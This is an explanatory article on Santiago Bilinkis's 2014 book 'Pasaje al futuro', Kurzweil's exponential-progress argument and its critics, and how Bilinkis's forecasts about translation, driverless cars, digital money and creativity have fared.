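# Santiago Bilinkis's "Pasaje al futuro" (2014): exponential technology, artificial intelligence and its forecasts a decade on

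## What is "Pasaje al futuro", and who wrote it?

*Pasaje al futuro: guía para abordar el viaje al mañana* is a book about technology for general readers by the Argentine entrepreneur Santiago Bilinkis. Sudamericana, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it in Buenos Aires in November 2014. It introduces Spanish-speaking readers to the changes that computing, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) might bring to their work, bodies and minds. Its outlook is close to that of the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who holds that technology advances ever faster and that machines will surpass human intelligence within decades. *Pasaje* means both "ticket" and "passage", and the subtitle means roughly "a guide to boarding the journey to tomorrow".

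### Santiago Bilinkis

Bilinkis, born in Buenos Aires in 1970, came to the subject from business. Revista BCR (2019), the magazine of the Rosario Board of Trade, reports that he graduated in economics from the Universidad de San Andrés with a gold medal. In 1997 he co-founded Officenet, which sold office supplies to companies. According to his agency's biography, HiCue Speakers' *Santiago Bilinkis*, he rose to chief executive as the firm became a leader in Argentina and Brazil. The American chain Staples bought Officenet in 2004, and Harvard Business School wrote a teaching case about its history. He later helped found other companies, including the video-game studio Wanako Games and the restaurant-booking service Restorando.

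By 2014 he had a second career explaining technology. He wrote a blog called *Riesgo y recompensa* ("Risk and reward"), and in 2010 he attended Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. In 2013 he appeared with Kurzweil in *2111*, a Discovery Channel documentary about the future. He has since added radio columns, a podcast, online videos, and books in 2019 and 2023. On his website, *Santiago Bilinkis*, he says he gives about sixty corporate talks a year. His degree is in economics and he spent his working life in companies, so he writes about laboratories as an interested outsider and tends to use the fate of firms as examples.

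### Two ideas the book depends on

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a fixed proportion in each equal period, so it doubles at regular intervals. *La digitalización del mundo y la economía que se viene* (Revista Consejo, 2015) reports a talk in which Bilinkis said that the power of personal computers doubles every two years. At that rate a computer is 32 times as powerful after ten years and about a thousand times as powerful after twenty, so a forecast that extends recent growth in a straight line will be far too low.

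The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence so exceeds human intelligence that change becomes too fast to foresee. Kurzweil dates it to 2045. The word comes from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil (2025), in the Portuguese edition of his book on the subject, stresses that he means it as a metaphor. He expects the rate of change to exceed what people can understand with their present intelligence, not to become infinite. Other writers use the term differently.

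### Editions and contents

The shared catalogue of Argentina's university libraries lists a second edition of *Pasaje al futuro*, published in 2015 with a copyright date of 2014. A biographical note on Bilinkis, apparently written between the release of his 2019 and 2023 books, gives the number of editions as six. Neither source distinguishes revised editions from reprints. Bilinkis now offers the book as a free download on his site, with no courses, memberships or paywalls.

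This account of the book's contents is based on the publisher's description, the library record, Bilinkis's site and a student thesis that used the book, not on the chapters themselves.

The publisher's English-language page, *Ticket to the Future* (2014), starts from the premise that exponential advances in computers and data processing have moved science further in the last ten years than in the five centuries before. Under steady exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, for example, the last step adds eight to a total of eight. The publisher's claim would therefore be true of anything that had doubled at least once in the decade, and computing power had doubled about five times. But scientific progress has no agreed unit, and faster processors alone don't show that science advanced more in that decade than in the centuries that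 included Newton and Darwin.

Bilinkis's own summary of the book lists three topics: AI, biotechnology and the future of work. He wrote it after AI had become the main subject of his career, so hindsight may have influenced the order. The blurb in the publisher's 2015 catalogue, by contrast, opens with four questions to the reader, none of which mentions AI. They concern a person who will live a thousand years, an artificial organ, a child with Einstein's intelligence or Steve Jobs's creativity, and a pill, though the catalogue cuts the last question short.

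An undergraduate thesis in business administration supports the same impression. Grandinetti's *El Futuro del Empleo* lists *Pasaje al futuro* among its sources, and parts of its summary and conclusions appear to repeat Bilinkis's wording. The writer of those passages calls the work a book, refers to his lectures, treats events of 2014 as recent, and mentions his seat on the advisory board of a foundation concerned with dangerous technologies, which would be unusual for a business student. Several phrases also closely match the publisher's description. This is still an inference, because Grandinetti also drew on a 2018 book by the journalist Andrés Oppenheimer and at least one of Bilinkis's blog posts.

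The book appears to open with a complaint that people planning ahead put great effort into analysing "the photo", the present state of things, and almost none into imagining "the film", how things will change. Its remedy is *prospectiva*, the systematic use of available information to reason about what comes next, often by building scenarios. Bilinkis distinguishes this from astrology and science fiction. His first example is the choice of a degree. A student who enrols today will see the result in five to ten years, and many choose professions that may not last that long.

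In his second example, a country makes the same mistake. Argentina uses large areas of flat, fertile land for cattle or for grain to feed animals, but he writes that a bioreactor may be able to produce meat within fifteen to thirty years. Singapore approved the sale of chicken grown this way in 2020, so the remaining questions are cost and scale. Then he asks anyone holding a paper copy to stop, feel the pages and smell the ink, because he expects both to become obsolete soon, like vinyl records and VHS tapes. That part has aged badly, since printed books are still widely sold, but he uses the example to argue that a new device feels alien before it feels useful, and that people have to give up something familiar to get the benefit.

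Bilinkis then asserts that the pace of change will itself increase, so that the present will look calm in retrospect, and that the coming changes will go much deeper than the move from paper to screens. The fields he names for these deeper changes are artificial biology, neuroscience and regenerative medicine, but not AI. AI does appear in the conclusions, in a list of powers he says people are about to acquire: designing creatures and new species, altering bodies and minds, developing non-biological intelligence and putting an end to death.

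The closing pages also include a disclaimer relevant to judging the book's forecasts. In the passage in Grandinetti, the writer says that the book, though about the future, "no es un libro de futurología" (is not a work of futurology), because almost everything in it has already happened. He admits to a little conjecture, then paraphrases the computer scientist Alan Kay, saying that the important thing about the future is to build it, not to predict it. The disclaimer is fair for a report on prototypes and laboratory results, but it fits poorly with the cover's promise of a thousand years of life and with the label "futurólogo", which Bilinkis's agency now uses for him.

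### A thousand years, and spare parts

The publisher's boldest claim in the blurb is that the first person able to live a thousand years has probably already been born. The idea had been in circulation for a decade, mostly thanks to the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who appeared in the same 2013 documentary as Bilinkis. De Grey's argument relies on a series of treatments, none of which has to add a thousand years by itself. Suppose that medicine can repair enough of the damage of ageing to give a sixty-year-old another twenty or thirty years. In that time, researchers will develop better repairs, which will extend the person's life further. If each year of research adds more than one year to the life a person has left, that person can put off death from ageing indefinitely.

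The argument depends entirely on the "if", which requires a first round of repair that works on people and then an unbroken run of improvements that arrive on time for centuries. The longest human life on record is 122 years. The claim also carries little risk for whoever makes it, because it could not come true before about the year 2900 and would fail only when everyone alive in 2014 had died.

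Bilinkis shared the ambition. In the talk that Revista Consejo reported, less than a year after the book came out, he called ageing, rather than disease, "the true ultimate enemy". He pointed to Calico, a biotechnology company created by Google, and said it aimed to raise life expectancy to 200 years within the next generation. That is a fifth of the figure on the blurb, but still more than twice the life expectancy in the richest countries at the time. A company's ambition is weak evidence that such lifespans are achievable. It does show that large sums were being invested in the field, which may be all he wanted the example to show.

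The blurb's promise about organs is more modest and vaguer. It says the day when an artificial organ can replace a diseased one is "not so far off". Surgeons had implanted mechanical hearts since the 1980s, so if those count, the day had already come. Bilinkis, at least in 2015, meant 3D-printed human organs. He said these would cut the risk of rejection to zero, presumably because they would be made from the patient's own cells. Revista Consejo reported this among advances that were already happening. Laboratories were printing tissue at the time, but nobody had transplanted a printed heart or kidney. A solid organ needs a working network of blood vessels, which a patch of tissue can do without.

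He went further in *Bilinkis*, an undated El Cronista interview from about the same period. He argued that some people will choose to replace healthy limbs once artificial body parts outperform biological ones and can be fitted without suffering. A few enthusiasts would go first, and everyone else, seeing them do better at everything, would begin to feel that they needed the replacements that had once horrified them. He expected this to take twenty to thirty years, which runs to the 2030s or 2040s. Only the first step of the forecast depends on engineering, and most of the rest concerns social pressure. The forecast is hard to reconcile with how people treat the devices they already have, since almost nobody gives up a working body part for a better tool they can carry in a pocket.

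The publisher only asks whether the reader would like a child with Einstein's intelligence, which doesn't commit Bilinkis to a method or a date.

### Readers and reception

The publisher classified the book as commercial non-fiction and presented it as an invitation to understand the present better and imagine what is coming. It is aimed at worried non-specialists who are choosing a degree, raising children or running a company. The blurb addresses them with the familiar *te*, and Bilinkis describes his work as a whole as suitable for anyone from a secondary-school pupil to someone with a doctorate.

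His audiences in the year after publication were narrower than that. Revista Consejo, the magazine of the professional council for accountants and economists in Buenos Aires, reported a talk he gave at the council's convention. In October 2015 he spoke about technology and employment at the annual conference of IDEA, an Argentine business institute. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which campaigns for a guaranteed minimum income, published a short notice of that speech, *Santiago Bilinkis, at The Future of Employment IDEA Annual Conference*. It described him as positive about society's capacity to improve its own well-being, and reported his complaint that much of society was in denial about technology.

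He mostly gave these professionals advice, which he based on stories about companies. At the council's convention he compared his listeners to people lying on a railway track with a train on the way, who could react in any way except by expecting it to stop. Kodak, he said, had tried to stop the train. People now took fifty times as many photographs as before, so Kodak's market had grown by as much, but the company went bankrupt because it clung to film. Canon adapted and doubled its shareholders' money. He asked the audience which of the two companies they wanted to be.

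The story is good but imprecise. Kodak earned its money from film and printing, and digital photographs need neither, so a fiftyfold rise in pictures didn't mean a fiftyfold rise in what Kodak could sell. One of its own engineers had built a digital camera in 1975. The company's main difficulty was that the new business paid worse than the old one. That is a harder problem than failing to see change coming, and advice to "embrace change" does little to solve it.

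Press coverage of him was uncritical. El Cronista introduced him as a graduate of the world's leading educational institution for the technology of the future, a description Singularity University might have used for itself. The newspaper did not challenge any of his dates. An undated report of another talk, La Nación's *En vez de repartir el dinero se podrá distribuir el trabajo*, ends with his remark that anyone who thinks change is risky should try the risk of not changing. Such interviews and conference reports show which audiences wanted to hear him, but they include no critic who checked the book's claims against the science and do not measure how it affected its readers' thinking.

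In a 2023 episode of the Multiverses podcast, *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*, Bilinkis recalled that in *Pasaje al futuro*, his first book, he had been "very optimistic" about how completely technology would change people's lives for good.

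## How does the exponential argument work, and what did Bilinkis take from Kurzweil?

Bilinkis's optimism depended on the claim that technological progress as a whole speeds up exponentially, because each advance helps to produce the next. Kurzweil (2005), the claim's best-known defender, calls this the law of accelerating returns in *The Singularity Is Near*. His argument moves in stages from computer chips, where the evidence is good, to the human mind, where the evidence was still thin when Bilinkis wrote.

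### From computer chips to the singularity

The argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a computer's calculating. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965. For decades, smaller transistors made each new chip faster and each calculation cheaper.

Kurzweil then looks at what computers used before chips, going back from separate transistors to vacuum tubes, electrical relays and punched-card machines like those of the 1890 US census. He works out how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy with each technology and finds exponential improvement across all five, including chips. On this view, Moore's law is only the latest part of an older trend.

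No single technology improves for ever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as engineers reach a limit. They shrank vacuum tubes, for example, until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors took over. Kurzweil expects such replacements to continue. As one curve flattens, money and effort go into finding a new technology, whose curve starts where the old one ended. His argument depends heavily on this step, because it is his answer to anyone who points to a physical limit.

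Kurzweil extends the pattern to everything that handles information, including biology. He said he could forecast the cost of reading one letter of DNA in 2012, while conceding that other things are hard to predict (Kurzweil, 2006). The Human Genome Project is one of his better examples. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought the fifteen-year target was hopeless. But if the amount sequenced doubles every year, the job takes between thirteen and fourteen years. In 2003, thirteen years after the start, the project's leaders announced that they had finished.

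Kurzweil then extends the argument much further by plotting milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with gaps between them that shrink from two billion years to fourteen. He concludes that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning changes in the basic technical approach to a problem, now doubles every ten years. This claim depends more on judgement than Moore's law, which rests on counting transistors, because someone has to decide what qualifies as a milestone and people remember recent history in more detail. Kurzweil replies that fifteen separate lists show the same pattern, but that is weak evidence if their compilers all shared a bias towards recent events. Theodore Modis, the physicist who merged those lists into the 28 milestones that Kurzweil uses, later rejected the singularity and argued that an S-curve fits the pattern better.

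The last step of the argument goes from hardware to minds. Computers match the brain's processing capacity, scanning reveals how the brain uses that capacity, and by 2029 AI reaches human level, meaning it can do the intellectual work that people can do. Such machines then design better ones, and the singularity follows in 2045. Kurzweil (2024) keeps the 2045 date in *La singolarità è più vicina*, the Italian edition of his sequel, though he says that from forty years away he could forecast only the general forces behind it.

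### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress. His unit is a year of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

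That way of counting gives a high total. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at the pace it starts with gives 10,230 years.

Some of his other figures come from the same generous method. He says the whole twentieth century amounts to about twenty years of progress at the 2000 pace, and 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) is about 20. He also says a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years, and 20 + 40 + 40 is exactly 100. But he says the first twenty years' worth will take fourteen years, while the decade-end method gives ten and smooth growth gives twelve and a half. So the figures don't all come from one calculation and are best read as illustrations.

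The result depends far more on the doubling time than on the method of calculation. If the pace doubles every twenty years, smooth growth gives about 900 years of progress in the century instead of 14,800.

The publisher's line comparing ten years with five centuries implicitly relies on the same assumption. It holds only if the pace of change doubles at least once a decade. If the pace doubles every twenty years instead, the last decade accounts for only 29 per cent of the total. Kurzweil's figure is also ten years, but that doesn't show that Bilinkis or his publisher borrowed it, since anyone making this claim needs a doubling time of ten years or less.

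If the pace of science had doubled every ten years since 1687, when Newton published the *Principia*, all the science of that year would equal about five thousandths of a second of science in 2014, which is a strange result. Kurzweil could answer that doubling used to take longer, but then the earlier centuries count for more, and the publisher's claim fails unless the pace has lately been doubling faster than once a decade.

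HiCue Speakers promotes Bilinkis's talks with a weaker version of the claim, that the next fifty years will bring more change than the last 5,000. This would be true even if the pace of change doubled only once every fifty years.

### Bilinkis at Singularity University

Bilinkis knew some of Kurzweil's ideas before he met him. In a March 2010 blog post, *SingularityU el paraíso para emprendedores geeks*, Bilinkis (2010) wrote that he had discovered Singularity University a few weeks earlier and was already saving up to attend. He added that he had touched on Kurzweil's ideas in a post about infinite life. So his interest in Kurzweil seems to have started at least partly with longevity, which is also the first topic in the book's blurb.

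Kurzweil had announced Singularity University in February 2009. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, he wanted to apply "exponentially growing information technologies" to problems such as health and poverty. NASA (2009) leased the school space at a research park in Silicon Valley and described a curriculum of ten fields, including future studies and forecasting. Nature Asia-Pacific (2010) reported that students paid $25,000 for ten weeks' tuition and food and that, despite its name, the school gave no degrees or credits. The magazine compared it to a combination of a think tank, a geeks' adventure camp and a business networking party.

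He got in that same year. In June, Bilinkis (2010) described in *Singularity University 10 semanas para pensar cómo arreglar el mundo* an opening day with Kurzweil, his co-founder Peter Diamandis and Larry Page of Google. The students would first learn the state of fields including biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics, neuroscience and AI, then study how those fields combine and what risks and moral dilemmas they raise. Finally, each team would work on one of five world problems: drinking water, waste, clean local energy, food, or space exploration as insurance against human extinction.

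The first lectures were about food production. Four years later Bilinkis used meat from a bioreactor as one of the book's opening examples, an idea he may have met in those lectures. The course covered risks from the start, so his optimism in 2014 wasn't the result of a school leaving them out.

The Discovery series *2111* is weaker evidence. *Original series 2111 premieres on November 19 in Discovery en Español* (Ramos-Weiner, 2011) describes six episodes about Latin America a hundred years ahead. HBO Max's catalogue entry *Robots* dates a second-season episode to 2012. Biographies of Bilinkis put his appearance in 2013, so he probably took part in the later season. Two people can appear in the same documentary without discussing anything, and Bilinkis had already spent a summer at Kurzweil's school by then.

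The course is therefore a documented source of Bilinkis's thinking, but specific borrowings in the book are harder to show. The publisher's description and the library record don't mention Kurzweil or the years 2029 and 2045, and they don't list the works the book cites. It is unclear from these sources whether a chapter adopts those dates. In the interview about replacement limbs, El Cronista quotes him giving timeframes of five, ten and twenty years for different technologies, with no reference to Kurzweil's timetable.

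Bilinkis also used a longer doubling time than Kurzweil. In the 2015 talk to accountants and economists, he said computers double in power every two years, the usual figure for Moore's law, while Kurzweil says computing capacity doubles roughly every year. Over twenty years, Kurzweil's rate gives about a millionfold gain, compared with about a thousandfold at Bilinkis's rate. On this evidence, it is clearer that Bilinkis shared the form of Kurzweil's argument and the warning against straight-line forecasts than that he shared the numbers.

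Readers could also find these ideas in Spanish outside Kurzweil's school. Cordeiro (2014), a Singularity University professor writing in a Peruvian journal, expected the singularity between 2029 and 2045. Lampadia's *La revolución de la IA* includes a Spanish translation of a January 2015 essay by the American blogger Tim Urban, who uses the film *Back to the Future* to explain accelerating returns. In 2014 the economist Javier Milei, who became Argentina's president in 2023, published an article about an "economic singularity", a sign that such ideas were circulating in Argentina when the book appeared.

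The school's chief executive also came to Buenos Aires to give talks. In El Cronista's *Rob Nail, CEO de Singularity University*, he described its mission as helping leaders understand exponentially changing technologies and apply them to humanity's great challenges.

### What critics said

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the whole style of reasoning, which follows exponential growth to its logical conclusion and arrives at the singularity. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple—and wrong". He thought the sheer boldness of the idea helped to dispel doubts about it.

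Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more technical case in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law and that past trends can end. They also argued that faster hardware isn't enough, because a machine with human abilities needs the right software, which they thought would require a deep understanding of how people think. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress toward that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system like the brain, the more they find that needs explaining.

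Kurzweil answered in the same magazine within days. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be endlessly complicated, because it has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression.

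The software reply is good, but it concerns one well-defined problem. The genome reply is weaker, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also needs years of experience to become useful.

Both sides tied AI too closely to the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would move slowly, and nobody has reverse-engineered a human brain. But engineers made machines much more capable without doing so. They trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the training produced the program. The complexity brake may be real, but it didn't slow AI down in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

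In *After Moore's law* (2016), The Economist declared the end of predictable improvement in hardware and said that progress was shifting to software, cloud computing and new chip designs. Kurzweil had already allowed for such a change, since in his theory one technology replaces another. In 2005 he thought the next one would be three-dimensional molecular computing, with carbon nanotubes as the most promising option.

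That replacement hasn't arrived in ordinary computers. AI companies turned to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, and bought enormous numbers of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the amount of computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. The growth Kurzweil cared about continued, but much of it came from spending more money. A company can't multiply its budget every year for decades, so this part of the growth will have to slow.

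A simpler complaint is that people use *exponencial*, like "exponential" in English, to mean "very fast". Savings at 1 per cent interest grow exponentially but take seventy years to double. Readers can't judge the speed of exponential growth without knowing what is growing and its doubling time. Kurzweil gives both for computing, but the publisher's blurb doesn't give both for science.

Kurzweil is also imprecise when he writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential trend suddenly becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. Any generation can therefore choose a scale that puts the knee in its own time.

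### The 2029 date now

Kurzweil has long given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he traces it to his earlier books. The standard for success is less settled. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that a judge who exchanges written messages with a machine and a person couldn't reliably tell which is which. A summary of another interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, gives a stricter standard: the machine must have expertise in thousands of fields and be able to combine insights from them, because passing the Turing test only requires matching an ordinary person.

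By the looser standard, he was arguably early enough. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, but only 36 per cent of the time without that instruction, so the result depended heavily on the instruction. The result also doesn't meet the terms of a $20,000 bet that Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours.

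The stricter standard is now the more interesting one. The strongest models of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their knowledge covers more fields than any human's. Their performance is still uneven, and their results are easier to trust where someone can check them. Even so, 2029 looks like a good forecast. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 50%.

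One good forecast date doesn't vindicate the whole theory, though, and plenty of forecasts in Kurzweil's 2005 book went worse. He expected the 2020s to bring devices that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but nothing like that exists.

He also tells a story about a 2003 conference where James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years. US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss eighteen years later, in 2021, but it works mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil's approach worked better for computing than for medicine, where a drug must go through years of trials however fast computers are.

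Kurzweil scored his own past predictions as 86 per cent correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives that figure alongside lower estimates from outsiders. Some of his forecasts are worded so loosely that the score depends a lot on who does the marking.

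## What did Bilinkis forecast about intelligent machines and work, and what happened?

Bilinkis's forecasts are easier to judge than Kurzweil's because he set short deadlines and mostly talked about things anyone can check. Several come from an undated interview with El Cronista, which can be dated roughly from two of his remarks. He said Google's driverless cars had covered more than a million kilometres, a total Google announced in April 2014. He also said Google had bought the leading robotics companies in the previous eighteen months, and those purchases took place in the second half of 2013. He was therefore speaking between the spring of 2014 and about the middle of 2015, within months of the book's publication.

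The table separates the direction of each forecast from its timing.

| Forecast | Due | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation matches an average translator (probably from the book) | 2020 | Right | About on time for simple text in major languages |
| Digital money | 2019–20 | Right about payments, wrong about banks | Roughly on time |
| Driverless cars on sale | 2024–25 | Right | Late for private buyers, early for taxis in a few cities |
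| Technologically enhanced bodies | 2034–45 | Open | Not yet due |
| Creativity falls last | No date | Wrong | Does not apply |
| Jobs "as we know them" disappear | Late 2027 or after | Partly right so far | Not yet due |

### Translators, drivers and postmen

Grandinetti's thesis contains the forecasts most likely to come from the book itself, in passages that appear to repeat Bilinkis. One passage describes a conversation with the head of Google Translate during a stay at Singularity University. Google regularly scored its own translations, apparently out of ten, and the score was then barely above 4. The company expected to reach 7, enough to compete with an average human translator, before the end of the decade. The writer expected progress from faster computers, more multilingual web pages to learn from, and millions of users correcting mistakes.

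That was a good forecast. Google switched to a neural network in 2016. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Yonghui Wu and colleagues (2016) asked bilingual people to score its translations from 0 to 6. English sentences translated into Spanish averaged 5.43, against 5.50 for human translators and 4.89 for the old system. The raters saw isolated sentences, which are easier to translate than a contract or a novel, and the gap between the network and human translators was wider for Chinese. Much of the improvement came from a new method, which wasn't among the three reasons. The University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* (2025) still describes significant accuracy problems in tools like Google Translate.

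Bilinkis also wrote that about 3 per cent of the population drives for a living, and that driverless vehicles would probably benefit the other 97 per cent but put many drivers out of work. In Argentina the bigger change so far has come from ride-hailing apps, which brought more people into driving.

The forecast about letters was close. Bilinkis cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American letter volumes, 68 billion in 2012, would keep falling by 4 per cent a year. That gives about 42 billion for 2024, and the US Postal Service handled about 44 billion pieces of first-class mail that year. But Bilinkis also concluded that postmen would disappear, and the United States still employs more than 300,000 mail carriers. They have to visit every address however few letters they carry, and people now order more parcels.

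The thesis also contains a warning that machines would do skilled office work. It was based on IBM's Watson, a question-answering system then moving into medicine, and Quill, a program that wrote sports and financial reports. The forecast was right, but neither product led the change. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022, and general-purpose language models overtook programs like Quill.

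### Driverless cars

Bilinkis told El Cronista that driverless cars were too expensive and not yet on the market, but would be available in ten years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It gave more than four million paid rides in 2024 and about fourteen million in 2025, in a few American cities. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

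He was describing a car that people own, though, with an interior redesigned for work or leisure. You would get out and tell it when to come back. When his deadline passed in 2025, no carmaker sold private buyers a car that could do this across ordinary roads. Mercedes-Benz offered a system that drove the car on certain motorways but needed a driver ready to take over, and Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" required constant supervision. Argentina had no commercial robotaxi service at the end of 2025, and buyers there could get cars with driver assistance, such as automatic braking and lane-keeping.

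Self-driving cars now operate as taxis, but the privately owned version Bilinkis described has not arrived. A taxi company can restrict its cars to streets it has mapped and send staff when one gets stuck. A private owner expects to drive anywhere, and a manufacturer that sells such a car is responsible for how it drives in all those places.

His claim that Google's cars had driven those million kilometres "sin un solo accidente" (without a single accident) was false if taken literally. In May 2015 Google disclosed eleven minor accidents in six years, over 1.7 million miles of automatic and manual driving. In seven, other drivers had hit its cars from behind, and Google said its software had caused none of the eleven. The first crash for which it accepted some responsibility happened in February 2016, when one of its cars pulled out in front of a bus.

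Even a perfect record over a million kilometres, or about 620,000 miles, would have shown little about deadly crashes. Americans then suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher.

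Bilinkis also expected driverless cars to end the congestion caused by people looking for parking. This is doubtful, because a car that leaves and comes back makes two extra trips. Adam Millard-Ball (2019) pointed out in *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* that letting an empty car drive slowly around the block may be cheaper than paying for a space.

Bilinkis raised the moral choice of whether to buy a car that might sacrifice its owner to save more lives. That choice has stayed mostly hypothetical. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of such cars for others but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

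### Money and bodies

Bilinkis expected digital money sooner than any other change on his list, calling it "a matter of five years", but he didn't define it. He said that everything changes when an analogue good becomes digital, as had happened with music and photography. He said banks were trying to block the change by law, which he compared to stopping a river with one hand, and that they would end up like Kodak if they didn't understand it. The remark about the law fits Bitcoin best, but the rest applies to any cashless payment.

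If he meant paying by phone, he was about right. Mercado Pago, the payments arm of the Argentine online retailer Mercado Libre, popularized paying by QR code from 2018, and in 2021 the central bank made different companies' codes compatible.

Cryptocurrency grew too, but Argentines use it largely to avoid holding pesos, more as a new way to save in dollars than as a replacement for everyday money. The research company Chainalysis estimated that they received about $91 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2024, and more than 60 per cent of the volume was in stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar.

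The banks survived, and the comparison with Kodak was a poor guide to their future. Digital cameras did away with Kodak's film, but bank deposits were already computer entries in 2014, so the analogue product was cash, which costs banks money to handle. Banks also lend, and a payment app doesn't replace that by moving money faster. Since 2020 Argentina's central bank has required payment companies to keep customers' balances in bank accounts, and in 2025 Mercado Pago announced that it would apply for a banking licence.

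The forecast about enhanced bodies is for some time between 2034 and 2045. In *Preparándose para los trabajos del futuro*, Bilinkis's example in 2019 was the Cybathlon, a 2016 contest in Zurich in which people with severe disabilities competed using bionic devices. That is still far from healthy people replacing their limbs.

### Creativity

Asked what technology couldn't reach, Bilinkis told El Cronista that creativity would be the last and hardest human ability for it to match, so children's time was best spent developing it. He didn't say machines would never be creative, so a machine doing something creative doesn't by itself prove him wrong. But he was wrong about the order, because machines could do creative work before they could do some other kinds of human work.

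The passages in Grandinetti put physical and repetitive work in the "first round" between people and machines and mental work in the second. But by the end of 2022 anyone could ask a program for a painting or a poem, years before anyone could buy a car that drove itself everywhere. Machines can learn to write and make pictures from billions of examples on the internet, and a bad poem hurts nobody, while a driverless car has to deal with rare events on real streets, where a mistake can kill someone.

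Bilinkis noticed part of this within a few years. In the talk reported by La Nación, given in late 2017 or later, he described AlphaGo Zero, a Google program that taught itself the board game Go in forty days and beat its predecessor. He said such machines innovate as well as calculate. Yet he also said that in ten years recruiters would look above all for innovation, creativity and continuous learning. If machines innovate, creativity is a less secure basis for a career than he suggested.

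The strongest evidence that machines can be creative now comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. It's hard to define creativity in a way that includes the mathematicians who tried to prove the conjecture but excludes the AI that succeeded, although people still chose the question.

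The evidence on the arts is more mixed. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with those ideas higher, especially when the writer was less creative, but these stories were also more like one another.

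Bilinkis overstated one thing in the La Nación talk when he said that AI was already better than any person at designing AI, so that progress would feed on itself. Programs of the time could search for good neural-network designs within limits that researchers set, which is a small part of designing AI. Even in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026).

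### What to study

In the interview from around the time of the book, Bilinkis asked whether children should go on studying languages when apps could already translate simultaneously, but admitted that his own children still went to a bilingual school. In an interview from the 2020s, reported by El Cronista, he was asked whether to study English or AI and chose AI, "always". He said translators and English teachers would gradually run out of work, and explained that a profession disappearing meant five people remaining where there had been five thousand.

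That would be a fall of 99.9 per cent, and nothing close to it has happened. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions and estimated that machine translation slowed the profession's growth, preventing about 28,000 translation jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. The direction of the forecast looks right, but the size of the effect is still uncertain because their data mostly predate the best language models. For children the question is different, since many people learn English to live or make friends in it, and an app helps with that only up to a point.

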